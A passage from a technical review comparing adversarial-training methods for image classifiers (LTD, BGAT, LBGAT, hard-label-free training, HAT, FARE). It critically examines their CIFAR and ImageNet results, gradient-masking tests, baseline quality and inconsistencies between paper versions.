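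The revised title calls the method "gradient masking-free", which is too strong. With the teacher's temperature at 15 or 20, students that had looked almost perfectly robust in training scored 0% under AutoAttack, which Chen and Lee themselves attribute to gradient masking. A fixed student temperature removes only one cause of masking, so LTD still needs the same tests as any other defence.

### How to test for gradient masking

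Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed the usual tests in 2018. They listed five results that should not occur if a network's gradients are informative:

- An attack with one gradient step succeeds more often than an attack with many. Extra steps should help the attacker.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which has full access to the network. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
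- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could turn the picture into a different one altogether.
- Random search within the limit finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

A defence can pass all five and still fail against an attack designed for it.

For LTD, Chen and Lee rely mainly on the black-box test, using AutoAttack's Square Attack. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The number of images on which Square succeeds after the gradient attacks have failed would therefore be informative, but Chen and Lee report only the combined score. They also don't report results for single-step attacks or larger perturbation limits.

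Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for LTD's published results at low temperatures. RobustBench can flag a model's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, and it has not flagged its LTD model on CIFAR-100. Its best known robust accuracy for that model equals the AutoAttack score, so it has no record of a stronger attack. A trained LTD student also adds no randomness and runs no optimisation when it classifies an image. According to RobustBench, randomness and optimisation at that stage often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

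### The results

Chen and Lee combined LTD with TRADES and with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP applies the idea of adversarial training to the network's weights. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at the shifted weights. This favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change a little. AWP works with either kind of label.

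The table gives natural accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the usual limit for each dataset. The two ImageNet models without LTD come from a transfer learning study by Salman and colleagues. WRN stands for WideResNet.

| Dataset and network | One-hot method | Natural, one-hot | Natural, LTD | Robust, one-hot | Robust, LTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 85.63% | 53.08% | 55.09% |
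| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 85.21% | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 60.38% | 64.32% | 28.86% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 68.46% | 68.10% | 38.14% | 42.08% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 64.02% | 62.40% | 34.96% | 36.82% |

Robust accuracy is higher with LTD in every row. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, LTD correctly classifies 201 more images under attack than TRADES and 73 more than AWP. The largest gain in the table, 3.94 points on ImageNet, is 197 images out of a fixed evaluation set of 5,000. Natural accuracy rises by almost four points on CIFAR-100 and falls by 1.6 points for the ImageNet ResNet-50. The best CIFAR-10 result, 58.19%, comes from a larger network, WRN-34-20, for which Chen and Lee give no comparable one-hot AWP model.

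LTD may do more for the balance between the two kinds of accuracy than for robust accuracy alone. Chen and Lee varied the weight of the self-alignment term from 3 to 7 with LTD and AWP together, and robust accuracy was highest at 6 on both CIFAR datasets. Lowering the weight to 3 cost little robust accuracy, however, and raised natural accuracy considerably:

| Dataset and method | Weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
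|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LTD with AWP | 3 | 87.66% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10, LTD with AWP | 6 | 85.15% | 56.91% |
| CIFAR-100, LTD with AWP | 3 | 66.67% | 30.63% |
| CIFAR-100, LTD with AWP | 6 | 63.31% | 31.13% |

At a weight of 3, the CIFAR-100 student beats the one-hot AWP model by 6.3 points in natural accuracy and 1.8 points in robust accuracy. But a one-hot model trained at a lower weight might also gain natural accuracy, and Chen and Lee did not train one.

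Chen and Lee present their CIFAR-100 result as the best at the time without extra data. Other methods have since passed it. For the same network, also without extra data, RobustBench lists 31.91% for a method that modifies the KL divergence and 31.85% for one based on data augmentation. These small gains suggest that it is hard to gain another point on this network without more images.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

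Measuring the effect of the labels would require two students trained with the same code and settings, one with the teacher's labels and one with one-hot labels. Chen and Lee don't report such a pair. They took their one-hot figures from the RobustBench leaderboard, where other groups had submitted models trained with their own code. The first row of the results table therefore compares models that differ in their training choices as well as their labels.

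The closest thing to a control is one run in Chen and Lee's temperature sweep. At temperature 1, a CIFAR-10 teacher's labels are nearly one-hot, and the student still scored 54.38%, 1.30 points above the TRADES figure. Only the remaining 0.71 points of the gain came with softer labels. Some of the 1.30 points may come from the few images on which the teacher is unsure, where the labels are softer, but differences in training are the more likely source of most of them.

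Another entry on the leaderboard supports this reading. Pang and colleagues, who studied how training settings affect robustness, reached 53.94% on the same network with one-hot labels and a loss that Chen and Lee describe as similar to their own. LTD's gain over that model is 1.15 points rather than 2.01.

The attack used during training may be one of the differences between LTD and TRADES. TRADES searches for the image that maximises the KL divergence between the student's two outputs, which requires no label, while LTD's attack uses the original label. Chen and Lee mention that another group improved TRADES by generating its adversarial examples with cross-entropy, which uses the label. If LTD's attack also uses cross-entropy, it could have produced part of the gain whatever kind of label was in the loss.

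Chance is another possible explanation, particularly for the gain of 0.73 points over AWP. If the two networks disagree on one test image in ten, the choice of test images alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 0.3 points. Retraining from a different random start would add more variation. Chen and Lee give only one figure for each setting, so this variation can't be measured directly, but their results for different weights of the self-alignment term give a rough idea of its size. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises by 0.1 to 0.2 points with each step in the weight from 3 to 6, then drops by 0.71 points from 6 to 7. That drop is about as large as the gain over AWP, and it may be a real effect or largely noise.

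The ImageNet gain is too large to be noise, but the comparison behind it is the least controlled. Salman and colleagues used standard adversarial training, whereas LTD uses a TRADES-style loss, so the loss function changed along with the labels. Chen and Lee attribute the gain to ImageNet's many ambiguous images and photographs of several objects. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the ResNet-50 gained only 1.86 points, less than half as much as the WRN-50-2, when both networks trained on the same images. Chen and Lee didn't compare the gain on ambiguous images with the gain on clear ones, or train on CIFAR-10 and score the results against human labels, either of which would have tested their explanation directly.

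Chen and Lee did not include label smoothing as a control in any of their experiments, so their results cannot show how much of any benefit comes from the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes and how much comes from lower confidence.

### Differences between published versions

The robust accuracy reported for LTD differs between versions of the paper. In November 2021, Chen and Lee reported 57.72% on CIFAR-10 and 30.36% on CIFAR-100. In their June 2023 version, they reported 58.19% and 31.13%, along with 42.08% on ImageNet. They kept these three figures in the November 2025 revision.

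RobustBench lists LTD at 64.07% natural and 30.59% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, lower than the 64.32% and 31.13% in the LTD paper. The leaderboard lists those higher figures under a different paper, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training*, also by Chen and Lee. *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models*, Chen's doctoral thesis (2025), treats data filtering and LTD as separate methods. Data filtering is meant to make adversarial training more efficient.

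The two entries probably describe the same model, since both accuracies match to the second decimal place. That model may have used both methods, or one of the papers may have the wrong figure. With the leaderboard's figure for LTD, the gain over AWP on CIFAR-100 falls from 2.27 points to 1.73. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard lists 57.71% for LTD with the deeper network, about half a point below the paper's 58.19%.

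The 2023 version also has smaller internal conflicts. Chen and Lee give the CIFAR-10 student with 55.09% robust accuracy a natural accuracy of 85.63% in one table and 86.20% in another. For the CIFAR-100 student with 31.13% robust accuracy, they give a natural accuracy of 64.32% in one place and 63.31% in another. The finding that LTD students do somewhat better than the published one-hot models still holds, but these conflicts make differences of half a point hard to interpret.

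### The trial with a robust teacher

Chen and Lee also tried LTD with an adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, the students' natural accuracy fell below 82%, compared with 85.63% for the student of a natural teacher. They consider this unacceptable and attribute it to the teacher's own lower natural accuracy.

LTD is especially sensitive to a robust teacher's mistakes because the student's loss doesn't contain the true label, so nothing in the clean term corrects them. A robust network also makes more mistakes on clean images than a natural one. The temperature may have contributed too, because a robust teacher's output is already soft and a temperature chosen for a confident natural teacher would make it much flatter. Chen and Lee don't give the temperature they used in this trial.

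Chen and Lee also do not report the robust accuracy of these students, so the trial shows only that a natural teacher is better for natural accuracy. Dong and colleagues raised robust accuracy with a robust teacher's labels, but they tuned the temperature and mixed in the true label. A robust teacher might also do better in LTD with those two changes. Chen and Lee call the choice of teacher an open problem and accept that adversarially trained networks may have learned features that could make a student more robust.

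## Can a clean model guide the student's outputs on adversarial inputs?

LTD trains the student's output on the clean image to match the teacher's label, and the self-alignment term extends this to the adversarial output. Other methods directly match the student's output on the adversarial image to a clean model's output on the original, so the clean model is still never run on attacked images. Students trained this way usually have higher natural accuracy than students trained on one-hot labels. Their gains in robust accuracy are mostly much smaller, and some disappear when the baseline is trained better.

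### Boundary-guided training

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, proposed two methods of this kind. The simpler one, boundary-guided adversarial training (BGAT), uses a natural teacher whose weights stay fixed. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the student minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x'),\,v(x)\big)$$

Here $z_\theta$ stands for the student's logits, $v$ for the teacher's logits, and MSE for the squared difference averaged over the classes. PGD still uses the true label to build $x'$, but the student's loss includes neither the true label nor the student's output on the clean image.

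Cui and colleagues expect the student to have high natural accuracy. PGD looks for the worst image within the limit, so a student that handles that image well should handle the clean one at least as well. The argument is a little loose, because PGD maximises cross-entropy while the student minimises squared error. They argue that the natural teacher also helps robustness because its logits reflect which classes resemble each other. Mistaking a dog for a cat is sometimes excusable, but an attack can make a robust network mistake a dog for a truck, and training on these logits discourages such mistakes.

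Logits carry this information even when the teacher's softmax output is nearly one-hot. For the picture of a cat with logits (10, 5, 0) for cat, dog and truck, squared error gives the gap between dog and truck as much weight as the gap between cat and dog. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed that distillation at a very high temperature approaches this kind of logit matching, so BGAT in effect uses a very soft label with no temperature to tune.

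Cui and colleagues compared BGAT with standard adversarial training, using a WideResNet-34-10 as the student and a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.031, just below 8/255. The table also includes LBGAT, their second method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
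| BGAT | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

BGAT gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gained 2.7 points of robust accuracy and almost seven points of natural accuracy. But its teacher was an ensemble of two large networks, a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2. Peterson and colleagues found that averaging networks can improve labels by itself, so a single natural teacher might do less well.

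BGAT also looks weaker when compared with TRADES, a stronger baseline. On CIFAR-100, a BGAT student without a self-alignment term reached 71.27% natural accuracy and 28.70% under PGD, while TRADES reached 56.51% and 30.94%. The fixed teacher raised natural accuracy by nearly 15 points but lowered robustness by more than two. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were almost level under PGD, and BGAT was four points ahead in natural accuracy.

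### A clean model that learns from the student

The second method, learnable boundary-guided adversarial training (LBGAT), trains both networks together from random weights. Writing $v_\phi$ for the logits of the clean model, whose parameters $\phi$ now change too, the loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x'),\,v_\phi(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,\mathrm{softmax}(v_\phi(x))\big)$$

with $\beta=1$. The cross-entropy term trains only the clean model. The squared error trains both networks, so it pulls the clean model towards the student as well as the student towards the clean model.

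Suppose the clean model gives the cat picture the logits (10, 5, 0) and the student gives its adversarial version (2, 3, −1). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the student's logits is (−5.3, −1.3, −0.7), so the update raises all three and raises "cat" the most. The clean model receives the same gradient with the signs reversed, so its cat logit falls the most. Cross-entropy pushes that logit back up, but with a gradient of only −0.007, because the clean model already gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. The clean model therefore drifts towards the student until it is uncertain enough for the cross-entropy gradient to balance the squared-error gradient.

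The clean model takes only clean images as input, but part of its training signal comes from a network given adversarial inputs, so it is no longer a purely natural teacher. Its labels improve by becoming easier for the student to match, even if they move away from the true class probabilities.

In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained LBGAT on CIFAR-10 with and without the feedback from the student to the clean model. With the feedback, the clean model was less accurate on clean images and the student was more robust under PGD. They then added a squared-error term that pulls only the clean model towards the student. The student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.23% without this term, 52.50% at a weight of 1, 53.71% at 2 and 53.49% at 3. Some loss of accuracy in the clean model seems to help, up to a point. The result tables leave out the students' natural accuracy, so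 it is unknown how much of it, if any, was lost as robustness increased.

The table above doesn't show whether a learnable clean model is better than a fixed one, because LBGAT's clean model was a single ResNet-18 and BGAT's teacher was the ensemble. It shows that the clean model can be much smaller than the student. But the two networks still need separate weights. When Cui and colleagues made them share convolutional layers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 fell by two to three points.

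In ablations on CIFAR-10, LBGAT with its original loss scored 57.55% under PGD. Adding a cross-entropy term that trains the student on the true label reduced this to 55.50%, with natural accuracy nearly unchanged. Replacing the squared error with KL divergence gave 56.10%. Both changes bring the student's target closer to one-hot, the second because a confident model's probabilities are nearly one-hot at temperature 1. Cui and colleagues take the results as evidence that the student should inherit the clean model's class boundaries unchanged. They used only PGD for these ablations, and differences of one or two points under PGD sometimes disappear under AutoAttack.

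### LBGAT under AutoAttack

Cui and colleagues also combined LBGAT with the TRADES self-alignment term for the comparison with TRADES. The weights in the table apply to that term.

| Method | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
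| LBGAT, weight 0 | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT, weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

With a self-alignment weight of 6, LBGAT beats TRADES by 0.50 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.47 on CIFAR-100. Without self-alignment, its robust accuracy is about the same as that of TRADES, but its natural accuracy is far higher, by 13.5 points on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT without self-alignment led TRADES by 2.08 points under PGD but by only 0.18 under AutoAttack, so the PGD evaluation overstated its advantage. BGAT's gains over standard adversarial training may also shrink under AutoAttack, but Cui and colleagues report only PGD figures for that comparison.

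Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain LBGAT's robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduces a stronger attack than AutoAttack, but it lowered the accuracy of two released LBGAT models on CIFAR-100 by only 0.15 and 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. Black-box attacks were also weaker than white-box ones, as expected when gradients aren't masked. An LBGAT student had 50.27% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against adversarial examples made for a TRADES network, compared with 33.01% under white-box PGD.

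The quality of the baseline is a bigger concern. The TRADES network that RobustBench lists at 53.08% is probably the same model as the one in the table, since both have a natural accuracy of 84.92%. Compared with 53.08%, LBGAT's gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.06 points. Liu and colleagues trained both methods themselves, using an LBGAT loss without self-alignment. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT scored 52.23% and TRADES 53.40%. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT scored 27.16% and TRADES 25.94%.

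Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, got much better results from TRADES with the same architecture. Over three runs on CIFAR-100, their TRADES models averaged 62.23% natural accuracy and 29.07% under AutoAttack. LBGAT at a weight of 6 is only 0.27 points higher in robustness and is 1.8 points lower in natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their TRADES models averaged 54.31% under AutoAttack, more than a point above LBGAT. LBGAT might also improve under their training settings, but its published gain on CIFAR-100 is no larger than the difference between the two groups' TRADES results. LBGAT's 70.03% natural accuracy without self-alignment is harder to attribute to training settings, since none of these TRADES models comes within seven points of it.

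### Training without hard labels

BGAT and LBGAT use the true label in the attack. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, take it out of the attack as well, so that true labels enter only through the earlier training of the natural teacher. The teacher $g$ is fixed and has the same architecture as the student $f_\theta$. The loss has three terms:

$$\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,g(x)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

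The first term matches the student's clean output to the teacher's, and the second matches the student's adversarial output to the same target. The third is the self-alignment term from TRADES, which the attack is designed to maximise. The main results come from a second variant, which replaces each KL divergence with the squared error between logits.

The teacher weight $\beta$ controls how much the student learns about the classes. If $\beta$ were zero, the student could minimize the loss by giving the same output for every image. Al-Najjar and colleagues prefer $\beta = 0.2$, which gives self-alignment five times the weight of either teacher term. Their TRADES baseline uses the same ratio of self-alignment to cross-entropy.

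The ResNet-18 students trained for 100 epochs. The results are averages over three runs, each evaluated at the epoch with the highest robustness on validation images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
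| Without hard labels | 86.33% | 50.56% | 62.25% | 24.20% |

The new method's natural accuracy is 2.24 points higher than that of TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 5.02 points higher on CIFAR-100, and its robust accuracy is 0.30 and 0.37 points higher. Al-Najjar and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied. Yang and colleagues, who also trained each model three times, found standard errors under AutoAttack of around 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and as much as 0.25 on CIFAR-100. If the runs here varied as much, three are barely enough to establish the robust accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, and the gain on CIFAR-100 could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because Al-Najjar and colleagues chose its weight using the same results they report, but used a published setting for TRADES.

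Their sweep over the teacher weight covers both variants. Each cell gives natural accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Teacher weight | CIFAR-10, logits | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-100, logits | CIFAR-100, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.12 / 50.90 | 79.96 / 49.91 | 52.88 / 22.39 | 55.73 / 24.33 |
| 0.1 | 84.06 / 50.76 | 81.62 / 49.63 | 59.08 / 23.93 | 57.68 / 25.09 |
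| 0.2 | 86.33 / 50.56 | 84.71 / 49.46 | 62.25 / 24.20 | 58.74 / 23.56 |
| 0.3 | 86.92 / 49.84 | 85.93 / 48.66 | 63.96 / 23.82 | 59.57 / 22.83 |
| 0.4 | 87.71 / 48.97 | 84.68 / 47.26 | 65.12 / 23.32 | 60.14 / 22.17 |

A higher teacher weight generally raises natural accuracy and, beyond a certain point, lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, logits outperform softmax outputs at every weight, in line with the ablation by Cui and colleagues, and the softmax variant never reaches the 50.26% robust accuracy of TRADES. The CIFAR-100 results are less clear-cut, with the softmax variant achieving the best robust accuracy of all, 25.09% at a weight of 0.1, 1.26 points above TRADES. With the same network and training code, the teacher's probabilities can evidently improve robustness on one dataset but not the other.

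If label noise causes robust overfitting, students trained without hard labels should overfit less. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training lost 0.91 points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last, TRADES lost 0.29, and the students without hard labels gained 0.07. This is the expected order, but overfitting was mild throughout, so this is a weak test.

Al-Najjar and colleagues also argue that soft labels should treat classes more evenly, since they don't force the student to be certain about classes that resemble others. They computed accuracy separately for each class and took the standard deviation across classes, in percentage points:

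| Method | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hard labels | 6.9 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| TRADES | 9.0 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 9.4 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 18.2 |

The spread between classes narrows noticeably only for natural accuracy. Some narrowing is likely whenever natural accuracy rises, because the best classes are already close to 100% and can't improve much. Under attack, the classes remain almost as unequal as before, so the soft labels have done little for the classes hardest to defend.

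### Helper-based adversarial training

Al-Najjar and colleagues cite helper-based adversarial training (HAT) as a precedent. HAT also relies on a naturally trained network, but uses it very differently. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes too far from the training images in some directions, and that this excessive margin lowers natural accuracy. To counter this, HAT adds training images with deliberately wrong labels.

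To the TRADES loss, HAT adds a third term with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(\arg\max_i\, g_i(x+\delta),\; f_\theta(x+2\delta)\Big)$$

HAT doubles the perturbation $\delta$ from the attack on the student to make a helper image $x+2\delta$, which can differ from the original by up to 16/255. The natural network $g$ classifies the ordinary adversarial image $x+\delta$, and its most probable class becomes the label of the helper image. Yang and colleagues write the loss in this form, as do Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) in *HALO*. The label is therefore hard and carries no information about the natural network's confidence or its ranking of the remaining classes.

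HAT also depends on the natural network's lack of robustness. If the attack on the student also makes the natural network classify a cat as a dog, the student learns to label the helper image "dog". It must still label any image within the usual limit "cat", so, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues put it, the student becomes invariant to attacks of the specified strength but less so beyond it. A robust network would more often return the true class, and the helper images would then widen the margin HAT is supposed to reduce.

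Two groups have compared HAT with TRADES, each over three runs. With a WideResNet-34-10, Yang and colleagues found that HAT raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.12 points and robust accuracy by 0.32. On CIFAR-100, it lowered natural accuracy by 1.81 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.35. With a ResNet-18, Al-Najjar and colleagues found that HAT raised natural accuracy by 1.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy fell by 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on CIFAR-100. These results broadly support the claim that HAT improves the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, though not on every dataset and network, but they are not evidence for soft labels. Yang and colleagues also proposed a method that uses no teacher and did better than HAT, reaching 87.65% natural accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It combines label smoothing with a self-alignment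 term that puts more weight on vulnerable images.

### Why natural accuracy gains more

The table below gives each method's change, in percentage points, relative to the TRADES models that the same group trained or tested. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Method and source | Dataset | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, weight 0 (Cui and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | +3.30 | +0.22 |
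| LBGAT, weight 0 (Cui and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | +13.53 | +0.18 |
| LBGAT, weight 6 (Cui and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | −2.94 | +0.50 |
| LBGAT, weight 6 (Cui and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | +3.93 | +2.47 |
| Without hard labels (Al-Najjar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | +2.24 | +0.30 |
| Without hard labels (Al-Najjar and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | +5.02 | +0.37 |
| HAT (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | +1.12 | +0.32 |
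| HAT (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | −1.81 | +0.35 |
| HAT (Al-Najjar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | +1.36 | −0.58 |
| HAT (Al-Najjar and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | −0.05 |

Natural accuracy gains more than robust accuracy in eight of the ten rows, and only one robust gain exceeds half a point.

How the gain divides between natural accuracy and robustness depends partly on which settings one compares, because every method here has a weight that trades one for the other. LBGAT without self-alignment is 4.75 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than TRADES with a weight of 1, which has almost the same natural accuracy. With a teacher weight of 0.1, the students without hard labels match the natural accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 and are 0.50 points more robust. A clean model's guidance seems to improve the trade-off, and in most of the published settings the improvement appears as higher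 natural accuracy.

The same pattern appears outside image classification. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, worked with CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors called embeddings, which can then be compared. Their method, FARE, starts from a copy of CLIP's image encoder and trains it so that its embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image:

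$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE uses the BGAT loss with embeddings in place of logits, and it needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues compared it with TeCoA, which trains the encoder adversarially on ImageNet's class labels. They used each encoder, trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255, in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Averaged over four datasets, FARE scored 71.1 on clean images against 61.6 for TeCoA, and 33.2 against 28.3 under attack at 2/255. Under attack at 4/255, FARE led by only 1.1 points. With OpenFlamingo, another such model, FARE led by 5.0 points on clean images but trailed by 1.4 under attack at 4/255.

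FARE has an advantage on clean images that a classifier wouldn't have, because LLaVA's language model was built around the original embeddings and works best with an encoder that preserves them. The frozen target still doesn't fully protect clean accuracy. *LORE* (2025) reports that larger perturbation limits substantially reduce clean accuracy and destabilize early training under FARE's loss.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest why clean guidance should help natural accuracy in particular. They assume that each class has two features, either of which is enough to recognise it. In their example, 60% of the images show both features, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A naturally trained network that has learned the first feature still has to learn the second to classify the images that show only the second.

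Adversarial training may not reward the network for learning a second feature, because a newly learned feature is easy to attack at first. With the values Zhou and Pei choose for their example, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 0.20 on images that show only that feature. It lowers that probability from 0.52 to 0.21 on images that show both features, because the attacker can now exploit the second one too. There are three times as many images with both features as with only the second, so the average robust error rises by about 0.15, and the network does better to ignore the second feature. Its natural accuracy then suffers on images that show only that feature.

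A natural teacher has learned both features, and training the student to match its outputs rewards learning the second one despite the initial disadvantage. That would explain why natural accuracy improves much more than robust accuracy, since the recovered feature stays easier to attack for some time. But Zhou and Pei chose the numbers in the example for illustration, and a one-hot label also gives the correct class for images that show only the second feature. Showing that the teacher's outputs provide the missing incentive would require replacing them with artificial logits, such as 10 for the true class and 0 for every other, and checking whether natural accuracy falls back. The ablations by Cui and colleagues and by Al-Najjar and colleagues don't include that control.

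## How do temperature, sharpening and mixing in the true label change the result?

Chen and Lee varied the temperature of a natural teacher for LTD students trained on CIFAR-10 without AWP. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack varied by no more than about 0.7 points between temperatures 1 and 8, but fell to zero by temperature 15.

The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how soft the labels are. It shows the probability of the top class if the highest logit exceeds each of the other nine by 14.4. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a study of defences against the copying of classifiers, reports this as the typical gap between the two highest logits of a ResNet-56 trained naturally on CIFAR-10.

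| Temperature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Approximate top probability in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot (published TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 1 |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% | 0.32 |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% | 0.27 |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% | 0.22 |
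| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% | 0.19 |

The approximation makes the labels look somewhat softer than they are, because most of a real teacher's remaining logits lie well below the second highest. At temperature 10, Ullah and Khojasteh measured a median top probability of 0.42, compared with 0.32 in the table.

LTD achieves about two thirds of its gain over the published TRADES figure at temperature 1, so the temperature 1 result is a better baseline than TRADES for judging the effect of softer labels. The best temperature improves on that baseline by 0.71 points of robust accuracy and 1.69 points of natural accuracy.

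Most of the robust gain over temperature 1 is already present at temperature 2, where a typical label still gives its top class about 0.99. But temperature 2 noticeably softens the labels of images the teacher is unsure about. If only two classes compete and their logits differ by 3.9, the tenth-percentile gap in Ullah and Khojasteh's data, the label is about (0.88, 0.12). A gain that came only from such images would fit the ambiguity argument well. However, Ullah and Khojasteh measured these gaps on images outside the training set, and a teacher is usually more certain about images it has memorised. The gain from temperature 1 to 2 is also only half a point, based on one student at each temperature.

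### The collapse at high temperatures

The student trained at temperature 15 has about the same natural accuracy as its teacher and no robustness. It is in effect an ordinary naturally trained network, even though it trained on adversarial examples throughout.

Chen and Lee argue that a high temperature moves probability from the true class to irrelevant ones, so the label no longer resembles the true class probabilities. They say this leads to gradient masking, as in defensive distillation.

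The table alone cannot confirm this account, because a network with no robustness scores 0% under AutoAttack whether or not its gradients are masked. The evidence for masking is the students' near-perfect robustness against the attack used in training, but that doesn't identify the cause. In defensive distillation, gradients vanish because the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1. A student that matches a label with a top probability of 0.22 is far from that point. If its own temperature is 1, the factor $p_t-1$ in the attacker's gradient is −0.78, which is larger in magnitude than for a confident student. The collapsed students must have defeated the training attack in some other way, perhaps by making the loss so uneven around each image that eight gradient steps fail to find an adversarial example.

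A change in the balance of the loss doesn't seem to explain the collapse either. Suppose the student matches the approximate labels from the table on clean images, but the attack swaps the probabilities of its top two classes. Raising the temperature from 5 to 15 reduces the self-alignment penalty for that swap from 1.81 to 0.13, before weighting. In the clean term, the extra loss for giving every class the same probability falls from 0.93 to 0.07. Both drop by a factor of about 14, so the flatter label doesn't favour natural accuracy over robustness.

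A high teacher temperature doesn't always have this effect. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, and their adversarially trained MobileNetV2 students kept 44.61% and 42.51% accuracy under PGD with two natural teachers. PGD doesn't always reveal gradient masking, but these students would have scored far higher if they had masked their gradients as thoroughly as the collapsed LTD students did. One likely reason is that Goldblum and colleagues also divide the student's logits by 30, so the student has to reproduce the large gaps between the teacher's logits, whereas an LTD student has to keep its own logits almost equal.

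### Choosing a temperature

Chen and Lee search for a temperature in two steps, and neither step guards against the collapse. They first check only the natural accuracy of networks trained on clean images, but an LTD student can keep a natural accuracy above 94% while losing all its robustness. They then look for the lowest LTD loss, but a student that defeats the training attack has a small self-alignment penalty, which lowers the loss. The collapse can be detected only by running a strong attack on the finished student.

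Chen and Lee also tried a temperature of 50 and rejected it because the natural accuracy, 86.63%, was too low. Their student at the chosen temperature of 5 has a lower natural accuracy, 86.20%, so the 86.63% probably comes from a network trained only on clean images in the first step, where about 94% is normal. They give no robust accuracy alongside the 86.63%.

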